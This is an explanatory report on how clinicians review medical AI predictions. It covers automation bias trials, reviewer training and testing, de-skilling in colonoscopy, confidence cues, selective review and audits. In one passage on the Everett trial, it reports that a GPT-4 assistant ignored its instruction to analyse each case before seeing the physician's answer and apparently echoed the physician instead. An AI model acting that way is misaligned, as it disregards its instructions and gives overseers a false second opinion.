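The clinicians whom AI misleads most easily can also gain the most from it. In the study of brain aneurysm scans, the inexperienced readers found 69% of the aneurysms without AI and all of them with it. Barring junior doctors from using the AI would protect them from its false alarms, but they would miss more aneurysms.

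Experience does not always help. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 endoscopists looked for early cancer in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet changes. When the AI was wrong and they had been right without it, the four experts switched to a wrong diagnosis in 5 of 18 cases (28%) and the others in 15 of 52 (29%). When the AI was right and they had been wrong without it, the experts corrected their diagnosis less often than the others, in 16 of 57 cases (28%) compared with 70 of 183 (38%).

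Four experts are too few to settle the matter, but a much larger study also gives reason not to choose reviewers by seniority. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) examined 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how AI assistance affected a radiologist's performance. A hospital therefore has to test its reviewers to find out who reviews well.

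### The trial of doctors with 20 hours of AI training

Clinical experience takes years to acquire, so a short course on AI would be an attractive alternative. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, *NEJM AI*) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

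In a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual sources, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers gave a random half of the doctors the original recommendations and the other half a version with deliberate errors for three of the six cases. The trial's registry entry, Veeva's *automation bias in physician llm diagnostic reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors.

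Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. The doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. The doctor's first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the faulty-advice group.

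These averages cover all six cases, but only three had faulty advice. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the faulty advice reduced the share of correct diagnoses in the cases where it appeared by about 29 percentage points, to roughly 62%.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not remove automation bias, but it can't show whether the training reduced it, because every participant had taken the course. Suppose untrained doctors would have scored 85% with good advice. If they would have scored 60% with the faulty advice, the course prevented about half of the drop in scores. If they would have scored 73%, it made no difference, and if they would have scored 80%, it made the doctors worse, perhaps by making them overconfident. The trial also had no group without AI, so it does not show that doctors did worse with the faulty advice than they would have done on their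 own.

In a companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed up to six cases each. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without it. The researchers concluded that doctors need AI education, but both groups had received it, so this trial also couldn't show whether training helps. It measured only the benefit of access to the model.

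Comparing different trials does not show whether the course helped. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians reasoned about as well with GPT-4 (76%) as without it (74%). The gain in Pakistan was much larger, but doctors without AI scored 43% there, compared with 74% in the earlier trial. The doctors or the cases must have been very different, and the doctors in Pakistan had much more room to improve.

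To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to assign some doctors to take the course and others not to, then give some in each group good AI advice and the rest faulty advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial of cues about the AI's accuracy, also enrolled only AI-trained physicians.

### What reviewers should know about the system

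A general course can't teach reviewers how the software in their own hospital tends to fail. They are also unlikely to work it out from daily use, because clinicians see one alert at a time and cannot judge from that how well a system performs across thousands of patients. For example, *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the sepsis tool that missed two-thirds of cases was used routinely by hospitals that did not recognise how poor it was. Only about 12% of its alerts were true.

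Suppose an AI is wrong for 5% of patients overall but for 15% of those with kidney disease, who make up a tenth of all patients. A reviewer who checks 200 predictions a month will see about 20 patients with kidney disease, and the AI will be wrong for three of them instead of the one its overall error rate would suggest. Some of those errors may never be discovered, and a reviewer could easily attribute the rest to chance. The vendor, or a hospital that pools results from all its reviewers, can detect the pattern much sooner.

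Sometimes the reviewer needs to know what the software was designed to predict. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that selected patients for extra care, using their predicted cost as a measure of illness. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm selected too few Black patients. In a simulation, selecting patients by a direct measure of illness raised the share who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor who saw only the score could not have discovered this problem, but one who knew that the score predicted spending could have looked for very ill patients with low past costs.

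| What the reviewer should know | Example | How it could change the review |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly the system predicts | Spending instead of illness | Look for ill patients with low past costs |
| How many alerts are true and how many cases it misses | Sepsis tool: 12% of alerts true, a third of cases found | Do not take the absence of an alert as reassurance |
| Error rates by patient group and type of finding | In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, all 33 AI marks on coarse calcifications were false alarms | Dismiss such marks more readily |
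| What information it ignores | Earlier mammograms, in the NHS arbitration study | Compare the images, without assuming that an unchanged finding is harmless |
| Which patients and uses it is unsuitable for | Many women with breast implants, in the same study | Read the images without AI |

If reviewers lack this information, they may guess. In the aneurysm study, many readers assumed that the vendor had designed the software to miss as little as possible, and they worried little about aneurysms it might overlook. They may have been right about this product, but it's dangerous to assume the same of other products.

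### Does information about the AI improve judgement?

There is little evidence that telling reviewers about an AI's limits helps them catch its errors, and a general warning does not seem to be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

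This is not very surprising, because a reviewer who is warned that an AI is often wrong still doesn't know which of its predictions are wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 predictions are wrong. A reviewer who knows only this has no reason to check one case more closely than another. But if the reviewer also knows that 50 of the errors occur among 100 patients with metal implants, they can check those 100 cases thoroughly and potentially catch half of all the errors. Information about specific failures should therefore be more useful than an overall error rate. Reviewers can apply it too broadly, though, as some readers in the NHS arbitration study evidently did when women had earlier mammograms.

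Information about a single prediction can also mislead. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI assistant that answers questions about skin disease and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each, first on their own and then with the assistant's answer and citations. They also judged whether each source supported the answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

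| | Physician saw a supporting source | Physician saw no supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations, because the assistant was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of them saw a supporting source, compared with 65.8% of the others. But they found a wrong answer much harder to resist when a source appeared to support it. The second row of the table contains only 48 decisions. The citations also may not have caused all of the difference, since physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been quicker to see support for the AI's. Still, a reviewer who checks only whether a citation seems to support the answer will miss errors of this kind.

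### Practising on the AI's mistakes

Reviewers may need to practise on examples of a system's errors, but introductions to new software can easily teach them to trust it instead. The aneurysm researchers first showed their readers five correct AI findings to build trust, and Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions. Both groups did this deliberately because they were studying automation bias, but a vendor's demonstration that contains only successes could have the same effect on hospital staff.

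Roser and colleagues propose a course that combines basic knowledge of AI with annotated examples of common failures and simulations that give immediate feedback. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, in which clinicians first assess the patient themselves and then look for contradictions. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits and then used a web application with a built-in chatbot.

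These ideas are reasonable, but they need controlled trials with real reviewers. Feedback is probably the most important part of training, because daily work provides little of it. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses an AI's mark may not learn of the cancer for three years, if ever. In training, the same radiologist could judge the AI's marks on 50 archived cases with known outcomes in an afternoon and see the right answer after each one.

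### Does working with AI erode clinical skill?

Reviewers need clinical skill to recognise wrong advice, so de-skilling, the loss of unaided skill after working with AI, would weaken their review. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible polyps on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

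The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), and the confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

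The study was observational, so something other than de-skilling may explain the drop:

- The patients changed. Those examined later were slightly younger and more often male, and their reasons for the examination differed somewhat. The drop remained after adjustment for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.
- The endoscopists may have been busier. The study counted 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including 734 with AI, even though the researchers had left out the first 100 at each centre after the introduction.
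- The endoscopists' habits may have changed without any loss of skill. If they searched less carefully on days without AI because they had got used to its marks, a reminder might be enough to restore their performance.

The harm to patients is also uncertain. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, so the endoscopists probably missed mainly less dangerous growths.

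A later trial found no de-skilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

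| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The trial does not refute the Polish study, because the confidence interval for experienced endoscopists includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23% after the AI's removal, almost as large as the Polish one. The measure would also have missed a decline limited to polyps smaller than 5 mm. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, "a reassuring signal". The evidence now suggests that a large loss of skill in colonoscopy is unlikely, but a modest one remains possible.

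There is even less evidence from other specialties. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that studies rarely mentioned de-skilling and had not tested for it systematically over time. The colonoscopy results may understate the risk of de-skilling for reviewers, because endoscopists who use AI still carry out the whole examination, while a doctor who only approves finished drafts gets much less practice at the original task.

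### Trainees who have always had AI

People can lose a skill through de-skilling, but some trainees may never acquire it. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who treat a language model as an answer engine may not learn to generate and prioritise possible diagnoses themselves. The Norwegian results fit this concern to some extent. Inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps while the AI was on, but after its removal they did no better than before they had it, once Pedersen and colleagues had adjusted for differences between patients.

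Trainees could also learn the AI's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers withdrew it, and the bias spread to ambiguous cases. The researchers suggest that participants had learned from the AI a new way to classify cases. A reviewer trained this way would struggle to catch the same AI's errors.

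Doctors who review an AI's predictions need to keep their own skill at the task, even if the AI performs it better, because they use that skill to check the AI. The very experienced radiologists who best resisted the wrong suggestions in 2023 had learned to read mammograms largely before modern AI, and hospitals may have few such people in 20 years. According to *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026), some hospitals are adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement.

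### What a competence test would contain

The AI Act will require hospitals to appoint competent, trained reviewers, but it does not specify how to test them. A certificate from a general AI course would be weak evidence of competence, since the doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed such a course. A useful test would measure clinical skill, knowledge of the system and practised judgement separately.

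In the test of clinical skill, the reviewer would assess cases without help from AI. The outcome of each case would already be known from a biopsy or long follow-up. Repeating this test every year would help the hospital notice de-skilling.

The hospital could test a reviewer's knowledge of the AI system by including cases for which the AI is unsuitable, such as a woman with breast implants, and seeing whether the reviewer notices. This is more informative than asking the reviewer what the manual says.

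To test practised judgement, the hospital would have the reviewer assess cases with the AI's predictions on the screen. The wrong predictions should be real errors by the product the hospital uses, including false alarms and misses, and the reviewer should not know how many there are. The hospital would then calculate the catch rate and the wrong-override rate separately, because a single accuracy score can be misleading. If the AI is right in 95% of the test cases, a reviewer who accepts every prediction scores 95% without catching any errors.

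The pass mark should reflect how often the AI is wrong in practice, not how often it is wrong in the test. Suppose a test contains 50 wrong predictions and 50 right ones, and a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones and rejects 6% of the right ones. They correct 30 errors and add three, which looks excellent. But if the AI is wrong only 5% of the time in practice, 1,000 predictions include 50 wrong ones and 950 right ones. The same reviewer would correct 30 of the wrong predictions and reject 57 of the right ones. They would pass the test but raise the number of errors on the ward from 50 to 77.

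A short test also gives only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches wrong predictions. If a reviewer catches 6 of 12, their true catch rate could plausibly be between 21% and 79%. If they catch 25 of 50, the range narrows to between 36% and 64%. An AI that is wrong 5% of the time would need about 1,000 ordinary cases to produce 50 errors, so a practical test has to contain a higher proportion of errors than daily work does. The extra errors may make reviewers more alert than usual, in which case their scores are closer to their best performance than to their average. Hospitals can make the estimates more reliable by combining results from several years, as long as the software stays the same.

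When the vendor updates the software, the hospital should replace the test cases with new ones based on the updated version's errors. Otherwise it will be testing whether reviewers can catch mistakes made by a version they no longer use.

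## Which arrangements make review work better, and should it be the main safeguard?

Even a competent reviewer catches more errors under some arrangements than under others. A hospital can change what the reviewer sees and when, decide which cases need a reviewer, and check the results afterwards. Researchers have tested some of these changes in randomised trials, but the case for others rests mostly on arithmetic and experience from other fields.

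### Recording the clinician's judgement first

A clinician who sees an AI prediction at the start may then look for evidence that fits it. A judgement-first arrangement hides the prediction until the clinician has entered a provisional answer, which they can then keep or change.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two sequences in a trial with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Some physicians could use the AI from the start. Others first answered with their usual resources, such as Google or a medical reference site, then pasted their answers into the AI, which compared them with its own analysis and commented on the differences.

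| Arrangement | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Usual resources only | 75% | Not reported |
| Own judgement first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI from the outset | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% (90% in the paper's abstract) | Not applicable |

The three-point difference between the two sequences was not statistically significant. But for the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who had the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.1 to 16. This counts against recording a judgement first, but the trial mostly measured how well physicians took up good advice. The AI alone had the highest average score, so any arrangement that drew physicians towards its answers would probably have raised their scores. To test whether recording a judgement first protects patients from wrong advice, researchers would have to compare the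 sequences on cases the AI gets wrong.

The AI in the trial had instructions to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. An AI that just repeats the physician's first guess is useless as a second opinion. Hospitals can avoid this by running the AI on the case alone and storing its output before giving it the physician's answer.

An older experiment suggests a different trade-off. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays and saw an AI's findings either from the start or only after making a provisional decision. Those who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found its advice less useful. A hospital that adopts this sequence might therefore raise both the catch rate and the wrong-override rate, a trade-off that worsens as the AI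 becomes more accurate.

Committing to an answer also doesn't make people stick to it. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians answered every question about skin disease alone before they saw the AI's answer. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer in 17 of 48 cases.

The main benefit of recording the reviewer's answer before they see the AI's may be better hospital records. If only the final answer is stored and it matches the AI's, nobody can tell whether the reviewer agreed independently or gave in. Storing the first answer as well shows which happened and, once the outcome is known, whether any change of answer helped the patient.

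The main drawback of the judgement-first sequence is that it takes longer. When Everett and colleagues left out six physicians who had not followed the instructions, it added 92 seconds per case, or about 15%. The sequence also suits AI-drafted messages poorly, because a doctor who writes a reply first no longer needs the draft. The doctor could instead note the suspected diagnosis and its urgency before opening the draft. In the case of the child with ketoacidosis, even that would have required the doctor to read the original message closely.

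### Warnings, and cues for individual cases

A warning about AI errors is easy to add, and its wording matters. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked volunteers to classify invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated. A simulated AI gave them advice that was systematically wrong for some samples. In the first experiment, with 175 university students, they told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and another that it was right 80% of the time. Although the two statements mean the same, the one emphasising errors did more to stop students from following wrong suggestions.

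In a second experiment, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also made people less likely to acquire the AI's bias. In the third experiment, people who had both AI and a warning made more errors than people who worked without AI, so the warning reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. The participants were not clinicians, and the task was easy enough to do well unaided. Still, a vendor could reasonably show the error rate on the screen instead of the accuracy.

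Cues for individual cases are more ambitious because they direct the reviewer to the predictions most likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested such a cue in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. Both groups assessed six written cases and could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

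One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, a numerical rating for the recommendation at hand and a traffic light. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) produced the rating by each stating their confidence in the recommendation. The trial's registry entry gives the rules for the colours:

| Signal | Average confidence of the three models |
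|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests |
| Orange | Above that accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Across all six cases, the group with the cues averaged 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the cues made no difference when the advice was right, they raised scores by about 15 points when it was wrong.

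This is the best evidence so far that a change to the screen can reduce automation bias among physicians. But the confidence interval is wide, so the true effect could be quite small. The physicians saw both kinds of cue together, so the trial can't show whether the traffic light worked or whether the reminder about general accuracy would have been enough. The reasoning score also can't be converted into a catch rate.

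### What happens when the cue is wrong?

The cue was probably more reliable in the trial than it would be in a hospital. In the trial, GPT-5.1 helped to rate recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors, so it had a fair chance of detecting a mistake it would not have made itself. In ordinary use it would rate its own recommendations, and a model that has misread a case may well misread it again when it rates its confidence. The other two models come from different companies, but they can make the same mistake.

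Averaging can also hide a low rating that would be useful to the reviewer. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85% and the three models rate a recommendation at 98%, 98% and 65%. The average is 87%, so the light is orange, and the reviewer doesn't see the 65%. Showing the lowest rating as well would fix this.

An error that a warning cue fails to mark red is more dangerous if the reviewer relaxes when there is no red mark. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer would catch 20 of 50 wrong predictions without a cue. With the cue, the reviewer catches 75% of the wrong predictions marked red but only 10% of the rest. If the cue marks 40 of the 50 red, the reviewer catches 31. If it marks only 20, the reviewer catches 18, fewer than without the cue. At these rates, the cue has to mark about 46% of the errors for the reviewer to catch as many as without it.

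The danger is realistic, since physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues found wrong answers much harder to resist when a source appeared to support them. Reviewers may also ignore a good cue, as the less experienced pathologists apparently did when their software reported low confidence. Running two extra models costs little compared with a physician's time, but a hospital should first measure how many real errors the cue detects.

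### Withholding doubtful advice

Software can also hide a doubtful prediction and leave the decision to the clinician. Developers often assume that clinicians will then decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states.

The clinicians chose treatments in 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can all cause it, sometimes together, so the AI gave a separate score for each. Each clinician worked through three cases without AI and then six with it. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw all the scores. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong scores.

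For these conditions, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw the wrong scores and 55% when the software withheld them. Withholding recovered less than half of the loss. That is disappointing because the researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong score, and only about 11% of the scores they hid were right. Real software would have to estimate which scores were wrong and would still show some of them.

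Clinicians who saw the message also left conditions untreated more often than they did without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. Perhaps they took the missing score as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had ticked a box confirming that a missing score did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues warn that in acute respiratory failure undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment. A hospital that introduces this feature should therefore check which kinds of error follow, as well as overall accuracy.

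### Sending only some cases to a reviewer

Instead of hiding predictions, a hospital can let the confident ones take effect without review and spend its reviewers' time on the rest. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 predictions, 500 of them wrong, and 300 of the errors are among the 2,000 predictions with the lowest confidence. The hospital has 100 hours for review. For the table, suppose also that reviewers catch twice the share of errors when they have five times as long for each case.

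| | Review all 10,000 | Review the 2,000 least certain |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 36 seconds | 3 minutes |
| AI errors among the reviewed cases | 500 | 300 |
| Catch rate | 30% | 60% |
| Errors corrected | 150 | 180 |
| Errors added, if reviewers wrongly override 2% | 190 | 34 |
| Errors remaining in all 10,000 | 540 | 354 |

Selective review does better here mainly because reviewers have fewer correct predictions to overrule. However, the AI made the other 200 errors with high confidence, so they never reach a reviewer. If the AI's confidence poorly predicts its accuracy, selective review loses most of its advantage.

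The hospital therefore also needs a rule that sends high-stakes predictions, such as those that would lead to surgery or the withdrawal of treatment, to a reviewer regardless of the AI's confidence. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of medical AI, recommends placing human oversight before high-consequence or irreversible actions instead of adding it as a nominal last step. In Europe, selective review also carries a legal risk, because a significant decision that nobody reviews can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR.

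### Inserting known test cases

A hospital rarely knows how many errors its reviewers miss, because accepting a wrong prediction looks the same as accepting a right one. It could find out by adding past cases with known outcomes to the daily queue, some with wrong AI predictions and some with right ones. Airports test luggage screeners the same way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays and records whether the screener reacts.

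A radiology service that reviews 7,200 predictions a month could add one test case for every 100 real ones. At three minutes each, the 72 tests would take 3.6 hours a month. If half of them contain wrong predictions and reviewers catch 18 of those 36, the service's true catch rate is probably between 33% and 67%. After a year of similar monthly results, the range narrows to 45–55%.

Reviewers should know that the queue contains tests, but not which cases they are. Knowing this may make them more careful, but if the tests never stop, patients benefit from the extra care. The software has to withdraw each test before anyone acts on it and should then show the reviewer the right answer. Publishing results for the whole service, rather than for named individuals, would reduce the fear that test scores will become another target.

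Testing reviewers with invented cases works best where they handle files remotely, as in radiology, screening and insurance. On a ward, a nurse would notice that the patient didn't exist. There is still little clinical evidence for the method, so a service should first check whether its reviewers can recognise the tests.

### Auditing accepted predictions as well as overrides

Test cases measure performance on errors the hospital already knows about, while an audit looks for new ones. In *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, the law professor Nicholson Price (2026) observes that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed. Regular reporting does not cover many of them, such as worse performance in particular groups of patients.

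Auditing only the overrides leaves out the errors that reviewers accepted. Suppose the same radiology service overrides 400 of its 7,200 predictions. Auditors recheck 100 of the overrides and find that 60 were right, which suggests that reviewers corrected about 240 errors and added about 160. The auditors then recheck 200 accepted predictions and find four wrong, so about 136 of the 6,800 accepted predictions were probably errors. Together these give

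catch rate = 240 / (240 + 136) = 64%

Four errors are too few for a precise estimate. The catch rate could be anywhere from 41% to 87%, allowing only for chance in the sample of accepted predictions. If the same pattern continues for a year, the range narrows to about 57% to 70%. At ten minutes per file, the audit takes 50 hours a month. Cervical screening offers a precedent, as US federal rules require laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of negative cases.

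Random sampling also deals with a weakness of supervising AI from a distance. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) compares such supervision to that of a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student appears at the office. Auditors who pick files at random can look for problems without waiting for a complaint.

Auditors also need someone with the power to switch the system off. According to Pakenham-Walsh (2026), in *The Lancet: Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues calls for community-owned governance with authority to suspend harmful systems. Suspension is realistic only if staff can still work without the AI, and *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* makes this ability one of the tests of meaningful oversight. A hospital that has dismissed the staff who used to do the work may have to keep a bad system running.

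### A sample protocol for a deterioration score

For example, a hospital might use an AI that predicts which ward patients are about to deteriorate and raises 30 alerts in each eight-hour shift. The figures in this example are illustrative, and a real hospital would have to test its own.

A nurse from the critical care outreach team, which visits at-risk patients outside intensive care, reviews every alert. The nurse has passed a test on this product, and a doctor is on call for second opinions.

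The nurse has six minutes per case. If the queue held only alerts, the nurse would know that the AI had flagged every patient, so the queue also includes five randomly chosen patients per shift whom the AI did not flag. The 35 cases take three and a half hours, and the queue formula gives an average wait of about five minutes. The nurse reads the record and enters low, moderate or high concern before the software shows whether there was an alert, with the score and the data behind it.

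The nurse can accept the alert, reject it or order a recheck within the hour, without a doctor's approval. The software places no orders until the nurse decides. If the nurse rejects an alert with one of the highest scores, the doctor looks at the case within 30 minutes, but the rejection stands in the meantime. If a patient's vital signs cross the hospital's emergency limits, the emergency team comes at once, whatever the AI predicts.

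**Which numbers the hospital reports each month:**

| Number | How the hospital obtains it | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Median review time, and share of reviews under one minute | Timestamps | Add staff or raise the alert threshold |
| Catch rate (false alerts rejected) and wrong-override rate (true alerts rejected) | Two clinicians recheck 100 rejected and 50 accepted alerts | Retrain reviewers, or change which alerts they see |
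| Cardiac arrests, deaths and emergency transfers to intensive care within 24 hours of a rejected alert | Every case, without sampling | Investigate each one |
| Patients who deteriorated without an alert | Every case, without sampling | Report the pattern to the vendor |
| Changes of judgement after seeing the score, and how many were right | Stored first judgements, compared with the audit | Add or remove accuracy cues |

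The two clinicians need to judge each alert from the record as it stood at the time, without seeing what the nurse decided. Otherwise, successful treatment would distort the audit. If a nurse accepts an alert and the patient recovers after a doctor gives antibiotics, the alert looks false when judged by the outcome alone.

The head of patient safety can suspend the score the same day, and the wards then go back to their vital-signs charts. Staffing the post around the clock takes about five full-time nurses, although they would have more than half of each shift for other outreach work. The audit takes another 50 hours a month if each clinician spends ten minutes on a file. A hospital that finds this too expensive may be promising more human review than it is willing to fund.

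### Critics who would shift the burden to developers and hospitals

Some critics think better review arrangements leave a larger problem unsolved. In *Clinician in the loop*, a BMJ analysis, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the AI's output could lead to unnecessary and harmful care. Overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and risking liability if the AI turns out to be right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that relying on clinicians in this way moves responsibility for the AI's safety from developers to doctors, who already work at the limits of their time and attention.

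Price (2025) adds in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that a suitable clinician may not be available. In an interview with Michigan Law, he gives the example of an AI that could do an ophthalmologist's work in places without one. If an ophthalmologist has to check every answer, the tool loses its value. Abulibdeh and colleagues similarly say that continuous oversight is unrealistic in poorer countries because clinicians there have too many patients.

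Some errors are also much easier to find outside patient care. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes one of Price's examples, an AI that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where it was trained but failed elsewhere because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings. A doctor reading one X-ray would be unlikely to notice this, but a test at a second hospital would reveal it. Price wants developers to test AI with minimal help from clinicians, and experts to audit random samples after it goes on sale. Where clinicians stay involved, he wants hospitals to define their task, since explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different job from checking whether it is correct.

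The measured catch rates support these critics, but their alternatives also have gaps. Tests before sale measure an AI's performance across many patients, so they can't reveal that one patient's blood sample is labelled with the wrong name. Monitoring usually finds a pattern only after it has affected several people. The main European duties on vendors and hospitals don't begin until late 2027 or 2028, so a hospital that dropped case-by-case review now could leave patients without either protection.

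The two approaches can coexist. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* would make developers responsible for documenting limitations and validating updates, hospitals for testing and monitoring locally, and clinicians for interpreting the output in the patient's context. This gives each duty to the party able to carry it out; an endoscopist, for example, cannot inspect the training data.

### Letting AI handle some cases alone

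Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research would divide the work between people and AI instead of having them do it together. Their 2025 editorial in *Radiology* proposes three models, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. In the first, the AI prepares the clinical background and the radiologist then interprets the images. In the second, the radiologist goes first and the AI drafts the report. In the third, AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others, and both work on the rest.

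The third model gives up universal review. An AI could clear normal screening images by itself and pass only abnormal ones to a radiologist. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement, in which the AI acts alone on cases that meet defined criteria and supports clinicians on the rest. In its favour, experiments have repeatedly found that when an AI is better than people at a task, people using the AI do worse than the AI alone. Dividing the cases prevents radiologists from wrongly overriding the AI on those it handles alone and gives them more time for the others.

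This arrangement depends on how well the AI sorts the cases. If it wrongly clears a cancer as normal, no radiologist will see the image until the next screening round or until symptoms appear. Radiologists may also read differently once they know the AI has passed a case to them, as clinicians did in the study by Jabbour and colleagues. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilots that measure accuracy and later outcomes, and for independent bodies to certify the AI for clinical use. Rajpurkar says AI cannot yet do the range of work that a senior medical resident does.

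In the *JAMA* essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel and colleagues go furthest, expecting AI alone to provide the best care in many cognitive tasks. They explicitly reject Robert Wachter's view that AI-aided physicians will be the highest tier of care and AI alone medicine's "economy class". Yet Emanuel and Wachter, with Alon Bergman, jointly propose licensing AI that acts alone and creating an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the US health department, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute. Licensing would at least put evidence about the AI before a regulator, instead of leaving each doctor to judge it.

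### Context, rare errors and someone to answer for the decision

Defenders of review argue that people contribute something the AI lacks. Medical Protection (2025), which defends doctors and dentists in legal disputes, says that human oversight rests on professional judgement. A doctor may also know things that aren't in the record, such as that a patient stopped taking a drug last week or would refuse surgery. Such knowledge gives the doctor a reason to override even a very accurate AI. The argument is weaker when the reviewer sees only the same file as the AI, as many remote reviewers do.

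The second reason to keep a reviewer is that they may catch rare, severe errors, although the ketoacidosis case shows that reviewers can miss them too. An automatic check for impossible doses or missing data might catch some of these errors at any hour, and more reliably than a tired doctor.

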